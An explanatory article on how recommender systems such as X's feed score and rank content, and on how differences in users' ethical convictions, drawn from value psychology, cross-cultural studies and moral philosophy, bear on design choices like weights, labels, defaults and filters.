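# How recommender systems should handle users whose ethical convictions differ

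## How recommender systems choose what people see

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a larger collection, usually without a search query. Recommenders fill social media feeds, pick the next video on a streaming service, arrange the front pages of news apps and suggest products in online shops. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) traces modern recommenders to the 1990s and explains that a search box cannot replace them because nobody can search for a news event they have not yet heard of.

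The people who use a large recommender system disagree about right and wrong. Some think it is wrong to show a child nudity or blasphemy, others think it is wrong to hide a sex-education series from a teenager, and a few think every barbecue show promotes cruelty to animals. One service has to recommend something to all of them, and however it ranks content, its designers take a side in some of these disputes, often without noticing. Finding where they do this requires knowing roughly how the system works.

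### From a large stock to a short list

A service with millions of items cannot run a careful calculation on each of them every time someone opens the app. It first gathers perhaps a few thousand promising-looking candidates, then runs the careful calculation only on those.

Systems use two old methods to gather items, and often in the later steps too. Content-based filtering recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, so someone who has watched five baking videos gets more videos about baking. Collaborative filtering offers each user what others with a similar history enjoyed. Stray and colleagues (2022), in the preprint of the same paper, summarize collaborative filtering as "people who liked this also liked that". The difference can matter a good deal for a user with strong convictions. A vegan who watches a lot of cooking videos may get a steakhouse tour from a collaborative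 filter because most other cooking fans like steak.

The best-documented large example is X, formerly Twitter. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code that X published in August 2026, describes two main sources of candidate posts. One returns recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the other searches for posts from other accounts that resemble what the user has responded to.

Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways. Most of these responses are forms of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. Twitter's model in 2023 predicted 15 of them, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*. X's model in August 2026 predicted about sixty, including the chance that the user will copy the link, mute the author or report the post, and the number of seconds they will spend looking at it. The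 predictions are based on the user's past likes, replies, viewing time, profile visits, blocks and mutes, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

The service then has to boil these predictions down to one number per item. It multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

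Recommender systems sort items by score, then usually run a few checks. X selects 50 posts by score, removes some of them under a separate set of rules, and shows 35. It selects the extra 15 so that removals leave no gaps.

### Where the weights come from

In 2023, Twitter published the weights its recommendation algorithm gave to different user actions. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for certain clicks through to a profile and 13.5 for a reply. These figures are out of date but still make a clear example of such weighting.

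Suppose the model gives post A a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and post B a 5% chance of each. Post A scores 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235, and post B scores 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.70. B ranks first, even though it is only a quarter as likely to be liked. The weight on replies is 13.5 whether B is a thoughtful question or a provocation that people cannot resist answering.

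Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* that in X's August 2026 weights, a like stayed at 0.5 and a reply was worth about 5. With these weights, the same two posts have closer scores, and with equal weights their order reverses.

| Weights | Like | Reply | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.235 | 0.70 |
| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.275 |
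| Equal weights, for comparison | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The switch happens when a reply counts for less than 3.75 likes. Users' behaviour can't settle which side of that line a service should be on. An engineer can test the prediction of 5% by waiting to see how many people reply, but whether a reply should count for 27 likes, ten or one depends on what the feed is for. A company can run experiments to find the weights that bring people back most often, but it has then already judged that bringing people back is the goal. A company that drops engagement as its goal still has to make such judgments. Stray and colleagues point out in their preprint that a rule against promoting false news doesn't determine which true stories to pick, so a designer who wants to avoid promoting bad content may still have to define what good content is.

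Twitter halved the weight of a reply relative to a retweet within the year. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, noted at the time that a reply was worth 27 retweets in the first version of the file.

A weight's size partly compensates for how rare an action is, which has misled many people who read X's code. People like posts all the time but seldom copy a link, so a copied link needs a large weight (20, in August) for its tiny probability to affect the score. This doesn't mean X considers a copied link forty times as valuable as a like. The weight of a report, −234, led to a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is wrong because the weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, and the formula never counts the likes or reports that a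 post has already received.

Other settings in the same code have little to do with rarity, and there the judgement is plain to see:

- When two people follow each other, the weight of a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20.
- Posts by strangers keep only 75% of their score.
- A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%.
- One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to about the fifteenth place in the feed.

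Someone at X decided how much friendship, variety and a fair chance for newcomers should count, and set those weights as decimal constants in a configuration file, where people can change them. *X just open sourced its algorithm* quotes the notes to X's 2026 code, in which the company announced that "we have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That claim applies to the system's predictions, not to the weights. A system that a company describes as pure machine learning can still depend on priorities that people chose.

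X changes these weights often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of a release from about the start of December 2026, Mick lists the weight for a like as 0.708. The weight for tapping "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Even at the August weight, a 1% chance of that tap would take 0.432 off post B, which would make its score negative and rank it below every post with a positive score. Mick also describes labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X, predicted replies to these posts no longer count in the ranking, although Mick could not confirm that the last switch for this is on.

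In October 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that the platform's recommender system would rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. The company is working to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on users' feeds uncertain.

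Outsiders therefore know a good deal about X's arithmetic but much less about why the model gives one post a 5% chance of a reply and another 1%. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argued in response to the 2023 release that data matters far more than code here, because the predictions come from patterns in the records of what users did.

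### Preference, value and conviction

Those records are, at best, evidence of preferences. A preference is what a person wants or would pick, whether or not they think it right. A value is something a person or group considers important in life. Stray and colleagues use nearly the same definition and list several dozen values relevant to recommenders, from entertainment and privacy to tradition, duty and environmental sustainability. Psychologists have their own lists, such as Schwartz's model of 19 basic values. An ethical conviction is a firm belief that something is right or wrong, and the person who holds it usually thinks it applies to others too.

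A person can enjoy a video and, without contradiction, think it wrong to recommend it. For example, a man might watch a prank video in which a teenager humiliates a shop assistant, and laugh all the way to the end. He also cares about kindness, and if asked, he would say that the service should not recommend such videos to anyone, including him. But the service's log shows only that he finished the video, and a system that ranks videos by completed views will show him more pranks.

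The "not interested" button doesn't solve this, because viewers tap it whether they are bored or appalled, and the model receives the same signal in both cases.

Convictions are harder to serve than tastes because they also concern what other people are shown. If someone dislikes jazz, the service can solve the problem by not playing them jazz. Someone who thinks bullfighting is wrong may be glad not to see bullfights, but they object to the service promoting bullfights to anyone, and personalising their own recommendations doesn't address that objection.

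Preferences can also conflict with values when a recommendation changes only what one user sees. Stray and colleagues give the example of a user whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder and who asks for dieting videos. If research shows that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people with the disorder, designers must decide whether the service may refuse the request, and whether it must. A designer who puts well-being first will lean towards refusing, while one who puts personal autonomy first will lean towards showing the videos. Nobody can determine from the user's clicks which designer is right.

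### Three users of one video service

Imagine three users of a video service with a broad catalogue. One is a devout parent whose children watch on the same account. Another is a secular liberal who thinks adults should see what they like and teenagers need frank information. The third is a vegan who opposes animal farming and thinks the public should know what happens on farms. All three like cooking shows and documentaries, so a recommender based on their viewing histories might treat them much the same.

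Users' ethical convictions start to matter before the system ranks anything, when the service chooses its catalogue. If the service has licensed no religious films, the system can't recommend one to a parent who wants them, however it weights its rankings. If the service has bought the rights to a season of bullfights, a vegan can object to the purchase itself, even if nobody has watched them yet.

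A person or a model then has to label the items, and the later steps act on those labels. "Graphic violence" and "education" are both accurate labels for a documentary filmed inside a slaughterhouse. The first may keep the film away from most viewers, and the second may put it in front of a school class. A cartoon about a girl with two mothers raises a similar difficulty. The liberal would readily label it "family", but the parent may feel misled by that label.

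Weights like X's will then rank the slaughterhouse film low, because few people enjoy it and many will leave early or tap "not interested". The vegan will answer that the film is important whether or not people enjoy it. The parent could say something similar about a sermon. The liberal may be fairly content with a ranking that follows what viewers choose, but less so if the sex-education series ranks low for the same reason.

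Defaults are the settings a user gets without choosing anything. Suppose the service offers a strict mode for families. If strict mode is on by default, the liberal's teenage nephew never comes across the sex-education series unless somebody changes the setting. If it is off, the parent's children may see the series before the parent finds the menu. Either household can change the setting, but the default determines which one has to.

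Removal is the crudest method, and it comes in degrees. X's rules can show a post, put it behind a warning, or drop it. They are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Following an author turns off 26 of the checks, so the same post can reach a follower and never appear in anyone else's recommendations. The video service could treat the slaughterhouse film the same way, keeping it available to the channel's subscribers but recommending it to no one. It could also use an ethical filter, a second step that removes or flags recommended items that conflict with stated ethical standards, and let each user state their own. The parent would then no longer see nudity and the vegan would no longer see steak, without changing what the liberal sees. But the service would still show bullfights to everyone who had not objected to them, and the vegan would still think it was doing wrong.

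## Why people's ethical convictions differ

A vegan who objects to bullfights and a viewer who enjoys them may disagree for any of several reasons. One of them may be wrong about what happens to the bull. Both may care about animals and old customs, but one may care more about the customs. They may hold different basic principles, or disagree about whether a bull's suffering matters morally at all. Most real disputes mix several of these reasons, but separating them helps because a designer can respond differently to each.

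### Four sources of disagreement

Some moral disagreements come from different beliefs about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of the death penalty, where people often take opposite sides because they disagree about its effects. Suppose the parent on the video service thinks the sex-education series will lead teenagers to have sex earlier, and the liberal thinks it will prevent pregnancies. Research could settle this, and the service could help by recommending accurate summaries of that research. To test whether the disagreement really comes from the facts, one could ask the parent whether she would accept the series if it turned out to delay sex. If she would still object, better information won't end the dispute.

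People can also agree on the facts but weigh shared values differently. The parent and the liberal both want children to be protected and to learn to think for themselves. For a fifteen-year-old, the parent puts protection first and the liberal puts independence first. A designer can let each household set its own balance if the two households don't have to share a feed.

Other disagreements are about basic principles or religious commitments. The parent believes that blasphemy is wrong because it offends God, while the liberal believes that an act can only be wrong if it harms somebody, so he gives blasphemy itself no weight. A study that found that a blasphemous comedy upset nobody would persuade him that the comedy was acceptable, but it wouldn't change her mind. The service can label the comedy so that she can avoid it. Where one rule has to cover both of them, the designer can look for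 a justification that both could accept.

Finally, people differ in their moral circles, the sets of beings whose interests they think matter. The vegan's circle includes pigs and hens, the parent's includes the unborn, and an environmentalist's may include people who will live in 2200. Two people can agree that it is wrong to kill an innocent person and still disagree about abortion, because they disagree about whether an embryo is a person. Kirkland et al. (2022) describe the circle widening over a long period, from kin and tribe among hunter-gatherers to whole cities after people took up farming.

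Disagreements about facts explain a small part of why people's ethical convictions differ. Whether fish feel pain is a scientific question, but someone can accept that they do and still deny that we owe them anything. Filters can help a vegan avoid seeing steak, but they don't protect cows. Collecting more user data doesn't help either, because cows, embryos and future people aren't users and can't give feedback. A designer who thinks their interests might matter has to account for them in some other way, such as a rule against promoting cruelty that applies to all users and that no single user can switch off.

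### What people value in 49 cultural groups

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz devised the model of values that dominates this research. He treats values as goals that guide people across many situations and that differ in importance. The current version arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as pleasure and excitement, go well together, while values on opposite sides, such as excitement and security, tend to conflict. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, which covers tradition, conformity and security. Self-enhancement, meaning power and achievement, lies opposite self-transcendence, which covers care for other people and for nature.

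Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) analysed answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Respondents read 57 one-sentence descriptions of people, three for each value, and rated how similar each person was to them on a six-point scale. The scores below show how important each value is relative to a person's other values, so zero is about average. The columns give the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile of the group averages for each value.

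| Value | Lower quarter | Middle | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to you | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Equality, justice and protection for all people | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Preserving the natural environment | −0.24 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| Tradition | −0.94 | −0.72 | −0.33 |
| Controlling other people | −1.56 | −1.40 | −1.11 |

Groups agree a good deal about values. In most of them, people rank caring for those close to them at or near the top and power over others at or near the bottom. But of the 19 values, tradition has the widest gap between the upper and lower quarter, so the parent's main concern may be one on which groups differ most.

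The questionnaire failed the statistical test that would allow a strict comparison of averages between groups, so the same score may mean somewhat different things in Ghana and Germany. Most groups were also convenience samples, and many were young: the average age was 19 in Costa Rica and 20 in Vietnam. Representative samples of whole populations might rate tradition higher. The evidence for the circular order of values was stronger, since all 19 values fell in the predicted order in the pooled data. However, Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly departed from the general pattern on one of the circle's two dimensions.

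People who share values can still hold opposite convictions. For example, people on both sides of the abortion dispute may rank caring as their most important value. Schwartz's model of 19 basic values also has gaps. It defines concern for nature as preserving the natural environment, so none of its values closely matches the concern of a vegan who cares mainly about the suffering of farm animals.

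### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory starts from reactions of approval and disgust, which are closer to convictions than Schwartz's general goals are. According to *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, the theory's central idea is that people everywhere share a few moral domains, which evolved in response to recurring social problems, and that cultures weigh them differently. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Decoding morality across cultures*, lists the original five as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

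*Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023) presents a new questionnaire built on data from 25 populations. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the kind of society most subjects of psychological research come from. The questionnaire splits fairness into equality, where everyone gets the same, and proportionality, where people get what they have earned.

The theory is best known for its account of disagreement within one country. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, studies repeatedly find that progressives prioritize care and especially equality, while conservatives consider all six foundations important and rate loyalty, authority and purity much higher than progressives do. The video service example fits this pattern quite well, since the liberal asks whom a nude scene harms, while the parent thinks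 it is degrading even if it harms nobody.

The count of five or six foundations is much less certain. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality measures, reports limited support for the original questionnaire outside the West and inconsistent results across 27 countries. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* found support for five foundations in 30 societies, though individual questions worked differently in Western and non-Western ones. According to *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, other critics think that two broad factors sometimes explain the answers well enough, or that loyalty and authority partly measure political ideology. Some think all the foundations are variations on a single concern about harm. Kara-Yakoubian adds that the respondents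 in the newer research had enough education to answer online. A designer can trust the contrast between progressives and conservatives more than any particular count of foundations.

In an experiment on nine moral issues, *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* found that arguments from care and fairness shifted the opinions of both liberals and conservatives, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity shifted only those of conservatives. Where arguments had an effect, they shifted opinion by about five points, a small change on the scale used. Respondents had read only a few sentences, so the experiment doesn't show what effect years of argument might have.

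### Moral rules across societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies from every major region, which can cover people who never fill in questionnaires. The researchers looked for moral judgements of seven behaviours: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property. They found 962 judgements in 3,460 paragraphs, and in 961 the behaviour was considered morally good. The exception came from a writer who reported that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired open theft because it showed dominance, though seven other passages describe the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

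The number is impressive, but the study's method made positive results easy to get. Coders could count the phrase "property rights" alone as moral approval of property. They found fair division in only 9 of the 60 societies, perhaps because the definition was narrow and the anthropologists were writing about other things. The study better supports the claim that societies rarely condemn these behaviours than the claim that every society praises all seven.

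Societies that share these rules can also disagree in ways that matter to a recommender. Under the study's coding instructions, a rule against theft counts even if it protects only members of one's own group, so two societies can share the rule and disagree about whom it covers. The researchers could not measure how strongly people held each rule or what they did when two rules conflicted. Their impression was that some societies put family before group while others did the reverse, and that some put revenge above group harmony.

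In comments printed with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people everywhere also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, which seem to have little to do with cooperation. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The harder-working player thought it fairer to divide the money by work done and the other thought an equal split was fairer, so each favoured the division that paid them more.

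*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by counting words from lists about each rule. The researchers again found most of the rules in most societies, but the word lists overcounted badly. The software found family duties 579 times in a set of paragraphs where human readers had found them 138 times. The researchers also found apparent counterexamples. The !Kung San of southern Africa place no value on fighting and have no ideal of the brave, aggressive man, and Bedouin sources describe stealing an enemy's cattle as a source of pride. Alfano and colleagues read such cases as conflicts between the seven rules. They may be right, but a theory that can explain every exception this way becomes hard to refute.

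People also share some finer moral judgements. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* found that both Russian and Western respondents judged harm to be worse when it was a means to an end rather than a side effect, when it resulted from action rather than inaction, and when it involved physical contact.

### History and genes

*Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) lists history, religion, kinship and markets among the reasons societies emphasise different parts of morality. In a well-known case study, the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett asked why some kinds of violence are more common among white Southerners than white Northerners in the United States. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they traced the difference to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults.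 Many early settlers of the South descended from herders, in Scotland for example, for whom a reputation for violent revenge helped deter cattle thieves. On this account, the attitude persisted for generations after the herding economy that made it useful had ended.

Genes probably play some part as well. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins agree more, researchers attribute part of the difference between people's views to genes, assuming that families treat fraternal twins about as similarly as identical twins. Curry and colleagues predict that moral attitudes are moderately heritable, and Alfano and colleagues say earlier research supports the prediction that the seven rules have genetically distinct mechanisms. Such results concern differences within the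 population studied, so they don't explain why Sweden and Ghana differ or show which of two disagreeing twins is right.

### Are some people simply wrong?

Knowing where the parent's and the liberal's convictions came from doesn't settle whether one of them is mistaken. Philosophers explain moral disagreement in several ways, and their answers to this question differ.

Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century historian of ideas, defended value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that can conflict and have no single correct ranking. Liberty and equality, for example, are both worth having, but a society sometimes has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Berlin still thought the values were real and that some ways of treating people were plainly inhuman. Pluralism explains the dispute about the fifteen-year-old rather well, since protection and independence are both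 good and neither adult need be mistaken. A utilitarian would reply that protection and independence can be compared by how much each adds to people's well-being. Pluralists also need to explain how to choose sensibly when there is no correct ranking, since a recommender has to choose every time it puts one film above another.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, gave an explanation that doesn't depend on pluralism being true. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he listed what he called the burdens of judgement, the reasons why careful and honest people still reach different conclusions:

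- The evidence is complex and points in different directions.
- People can agree about which considerations matter and weigh them differently.
- Moral and political concepts are vague, so hard cases need interpretation.
- Each person's whole course of life affects how they weigh evidence and values.
- There are often good considerations on both sides of a question.
- No society has room for every value, so it has to select some and restrict others.

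Disagreement is reasonable when it persists among informed people who reason carefully and in good faith. For example, a viewer who grew up on a farm and one who has never seen an animal die may watch a slaughterhouse film with equal care and reach opposite conclusions. Rawls allowed that one of them may be right, but he wanted to know what rules they could still justify to each other.

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or group. When a vegan says that eating meat is wrong and a farmer says that it isn't, both may be right by their own standards. This explains why such arguments can go on for years without either side finding the other's mistake. The usual objection is that if the vegan only means "wrong by my standards" and the farmer only means "fine by mine", they aren't contradicting each other, yet they think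 they are. Some relativists reply that the two have conflicting attitudes rather than conflicting beliefs. Others reply that both are talking about a single claim whose truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it.

Moral realists think that some moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone believes, so in many disputes somebody is mistaken. They point to causes of error such as false beliefs about facts, prejudice, self-interest and too little reflection. People who profit from a practice are bad at noticing what is wrong with it, as slaveholders were. Realists can also say that people discovered that slavery was wrong, which is how most people see its near-universal rejection today. Enoch stresses in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism?* that realism is only the view that there are some objective moral truths, so realists need not claim that every moral question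 has an answer. A realist can therefore accept some of Berlin's pluralism and say that the dispute between the vegan and the farmer has a correct answer, while the one between the parent and the liberal may not.

### Mackie's argument from disagreement

The best-known attempt to use disagreement against realism comes from the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, in his 1977 book *Ethics*. He concluded that there are no objective values at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

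1. Moral codes differ between societies and periods, and between groups within one society.
2. Disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no fact to disagree about. Scientists disagree too, but they do so because they are drawing conclusions from too little evidence.
3. Moral disagreement mostly has another cause. People come to approve of the way of life they take part in: they favour monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round.
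4. This explains the differences better than the idea that everyone perceives the same objective values and most people perceive them badly.
5. If we can explain moral beliefs without objective values, we have no good reason to think such values exist.

Mackie left the final premise largely unstated, but he needs something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the explanation from ways of life is neutral about whether people's convictions are right. People might approve of monogamy because they grew up with it, and monogamy might also be right.

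Critics also dispute the other premises. They argue that the differences between moral codes may be shallower than they look. Two societies might disagree about polygamy because their circumstances differ, even though both apply the same deeper principle about the welfare of families. Mackie knew of this reply but thought it didn't go far enough. The study of 60 societies partly supports the critics because it found a good deal of agreement, but it didn't measure how societies rank their rules, and much of the disagreement may be about that ranking.

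The contrast with science is also open to doubt. Many moral disputes do rest on poor evidence, as disputes about the death penalty often do. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people have pursued secular ethics for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement. Mackie's defenders need examples of disagreements that would survive full information and careful thought. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively proposed the Southern culture of honour as an example, since ignorance of facts doesn't seem to explain it. Nobody has shown that the two sides would still disagree after long and systematic reflection, and philosophers don't agree on what counts as good reflection.

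Another objection is that Mackie's argument undermines his own conclusion. Philosophers disagree at least as stubbornly about whether objective values exist as they do about eating meat. If stubborn disagreement showed that a question has no true answer, Mackie's conclusion would not be true either. His defenders can fairly reply that his argument depends on what causes moral disagreement, not on how much of it there is. But the argument then depends entirely on his claim about those causes, which neither anthropologists nor psychologists have established.

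The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are wrong than to think you are. She applies this to contested questions such as meat-eating and capital punishment. Her principle is controversial, and it doesn't undermine widely shared beliefs, such as the belief that pain is bad. But it gives a designer who feels certain about whether eating meat is wrong a reason to ask what exactly the other side has overlooked.

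### Why disagreement doesn't prove relativism or tolerance

The disagreement between the vegan and the farmer does not prove relativism, the view that both are right by their own standards. One of them could be right, or both could be wrong. Mackie thought both were wrong, because he denied that anything is objectively right or wrong. Relativists need a further argument, such as that their view better explains how people use moral words.

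Moral disagreement doesn't by itself establish a duty of tolerance, though many people also infer one from it. In 1947 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association argued that differences between cultures should be respected because science had found no way to rank them. But if moral claims are true only relative to a group's standards, then so is the claim that we should tolerate others. A society whose standards require it to suppress blasphemy would have no duty to tolerate it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams made this objection in the 1970s, and it still applies to any attempt to base a universal duty on relativism.

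A moral realist can be tolerant. A devout parent may believe that she is right about God but also that forced worship is worthless, that the state is a bad judge of religious truth, or that other people are entitled to make their own mistakes. A company that wants to treat its users' convictions with respect has to give reasons like these, because disagreement among users doesn't by itself justify that respect.

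### Which design questions depend on the answer

Designers cannot wait for philosophers to settle these disputes, and many design decisions don't depend on the outcome. Realists, relativists and pluralists can all agree that a vegan should be able to keep steak out of her own recommendations, and that the service should not present false claims about farming as true. Whichever view designers hold, they still have to decide which film comes first on a shared front page.

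Whether rules should differ between countries is a harder question. *The Relativistic Car*, an article on the ethics of self-driving vehicles, sets out the implications for any technology used across cultures. If most people in one country think an action right and most in another think it wrong, cultural relativism implies that it is right for members of the first and wrong for members of the second. Universalism, the view that the same moral verdict holds for everyone, rules this out. Suppose the video service recommends the cartoon about a girl with two mothers in one country and hides it in another. A cultural relativist may think both decisions right. A universalist who thinks it wrong to hide the cartoon will think so in both countries, although she might accept different rules where the law or the risk of violence leaves no better option.

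Relativism also provides no way to choose which group's standards apply. The parent belongs to a country, a church and a family, and their standards may conflict. A service that sorts users by country makes this choice for them.

How much a poll can prove about ethics depends on what makes something right. Suppose a poll finds that 80% of users see nothing wrong with factory farming. If the majority's standards determine what is right for a group, the poll nearly settles the question for those users. A moral realist, who thinks right and wrong don't depend on people's opinions, would consider it weak evidence at best, since a similar poll might once have favoured slavery. Whichever view is correct, the service could still use the poll to predict which rule most users will tolerate.

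How a designer explains ethical disagreement matters most for people who disagree with their own society. If a society's standards determine what is right for its members, a reformer who rejects those standards is wrong until enough people adopt her view. A realist accepts that she may already be right, and so has a reason to keep a film about slaughterhouses where people can find it, even if most viewers dislike it. A pluralist has a reason to keep it there because it may express a value that the majority ranks low without being mistaken. A relativist who ties morality to personal rather than social standards need not side with the majority either. But a designer who treats the majority's standards as final will struggle to justify showing the film outside vegans' own feeds.

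## Whether designers can assume that users share their values

A designer who doesn't want to follow the majority may fall back on her own judgement. She opens the app, looks at the ranking and asks herself whether it seems right. In doing so she treats her own values as a guide to what the service should recommend to everyone else, and she could mean any of three things by that:

- Users already hold the same values.
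- Users don't all hold them, but they would if they knew the facts and thought carefully.
- The values are right, whether or not users would ever accept them.

If a survey shows that many users disagree with a designer's values, she can easily switch to claiming that they would agree after some thought. If they think about it and still disagree, she can claim that they are wrong. Each claim needs its own support. A survey only shows what users believe now. To act on the claim that her values are right, she needs to argue both that they are true and that she has the authority to apply them to other people.

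### Do users already hold the same values?

The assumption that users share the designers' values can't be literally true of any large service. The parent and the liberal disagree about the sex-education series, so no designer can agree with both.

Americans are divided about AI too. Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, analysed the answers of 2,105 US adults to 62 survey questions from September 2021, such as how responsible it is to use AI for self-driving cars or personal assistants. They grouped respondents whose answers suggested a common set of beliefs, without fixing the number of groups in advance. They found four groups. The largest had 1,217 members, only 58% of the respondents, and the others had 504, 218 and 166.

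A designer could claim more modestly that her values are typical, so her guesses will be about right for most people. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), the best-known test of this claim, surveyed a representative sample of the US public, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data for AI systems) and AI practitioners. Respondents picked the five most important of 12 values drawn from published AI guidelines. They also rated seven of the values in particular settings and said which should take priority when two conflicted.

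| Group | Took part | Left after attention checks | Values they picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 743 | 516 | Safety most often (76%), then performance, privacy and accountability (each over 60%) |
| Crowdworkers | 755 | 607 | Much the same, but accountability less often |
| AI practitioners | 175 | 140 | Fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often than the public; safety and performance less often |

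Practitioners and the public share four of the five values that each group picked most often: safety, privacy, accountability and transparency. The practitioners' other value is fairness, and the public's is performance, meaning that the system gives good, accurate results.

Practitioners also rated most values as slightly less important than the public did. After adjusting for gender, ethnicity, politics and other factors, the gaps ranged from about 0.06 for safety to 0.10 for accountability, which is at most about half a step on the five-point answer scale. Typical ratings were around 0.8. Practitioners also rated fairness slightly lower, although they picked it more often than the public did when they had to choose five values.

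One setting, a streaming company that recommends films, made more difference to the fairness ratings than the respondent's job did. People rated fairness 0.18 lower for the film recommender than for a bank's loan system, about three times the gap between practitioners and the public. When fairness conflicted with performance, respondents favoured fairness at the bank and performance at the streaming company. A designer who learned her priorities on one kind of product may therefore misjudge what people want from another.

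The survey measured priorities for AI systems, not moral convictions at large. Someone who puts safety first may hold any view about blasphemy or bullfighting. Most of the practitioners had answered a call on Twitter, so they may not represent their profession. Of these practitioners, 52% leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public. Since progressives and conservatives differ so much over purity and authority, the practitioners may well be further from the public on nudity than on privacy, but Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask about that.

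### The same word can mean different things

Designers and users can also share a value but want different things from it. Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners of a large Chinese platform that recommends restaurants, travel and entertainment. Both groups cared about fairness. Practitioners mostly worried about the whole marketplace, such as whether similar shops were shown equally often, while users worried about their own treatment, such as paying more than another customer for the same thing.

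Practitioners and users defined privacy in nearly the same way but still disagreed about it. Practitioners thought they protected privacy by asking for consent and removing names from the data. Some users objected to the system inferring anything about them, however carefully the data was handled. Others suspected the platform of sharing data because they had seen other companies do it.

Practitioners judged accuracy by averages such as the share of recommendations that people clicked. One user said that she ignores most bad suggestions, but that one food makes her feel so sick that she may not eat anything. Both kinds of suggestion count as misses in the averages, even though the second affects her more. A vegan who sees a steakhouse tour at the top of her feed could make the same complaint.

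Designers sometimes care more about a value than users do. Practitioners at the platform wanted to make the whole recommendation process more transparent, while many users wanted an explanation only when something had gone wrong. The practitioners had already labeled items with short reasons such as "delicious and hygienic for eating", but several users had never noticed them.

The interviews covered one platform, and all the users were aged 20 to 40, so they can't show how common these mismatches are. They also dealt more with everyday purchases than with deep convictions. But they do give teams a reason to keep checking for mismatches after staff and users have chosen the same word on a questionnaire.

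### Why designers overestimate agreement

People tend to think their own choices are more common than people who chose differently think they are. Psychologists call this the false-consensus effect, after experiments that Ross, Greene and House published in 1977 in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. In the first, 320 Stanford students read short stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a supermarket asks a shopper to sign a release so that it can use their filmed praise in an advertisement. Students who would have signed guessed that 76% of their peers would sign, while those who would have refused guessed that 57% would.

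The researchers then tested a real choice by asking 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sign that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Forty-eight agreed and 32 refused. Those who agreed guessed on average that 62% of students would agree, while those who refused guessed 33%, so both groups thought they were in the majority. The first group's guess was close to the actual figure of 60%, but the second group's was 27 points too low.

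The students also judged each other's characters. Those who refused to wear the sign drew much stronger conclusions about someone who had agreed than about someone who had refused, while those who agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. A designer who sees nothing wrong with nudity might likewise conclude from a parent's complaint that the parent is prudish, and never ask whether the default setting is wrong.

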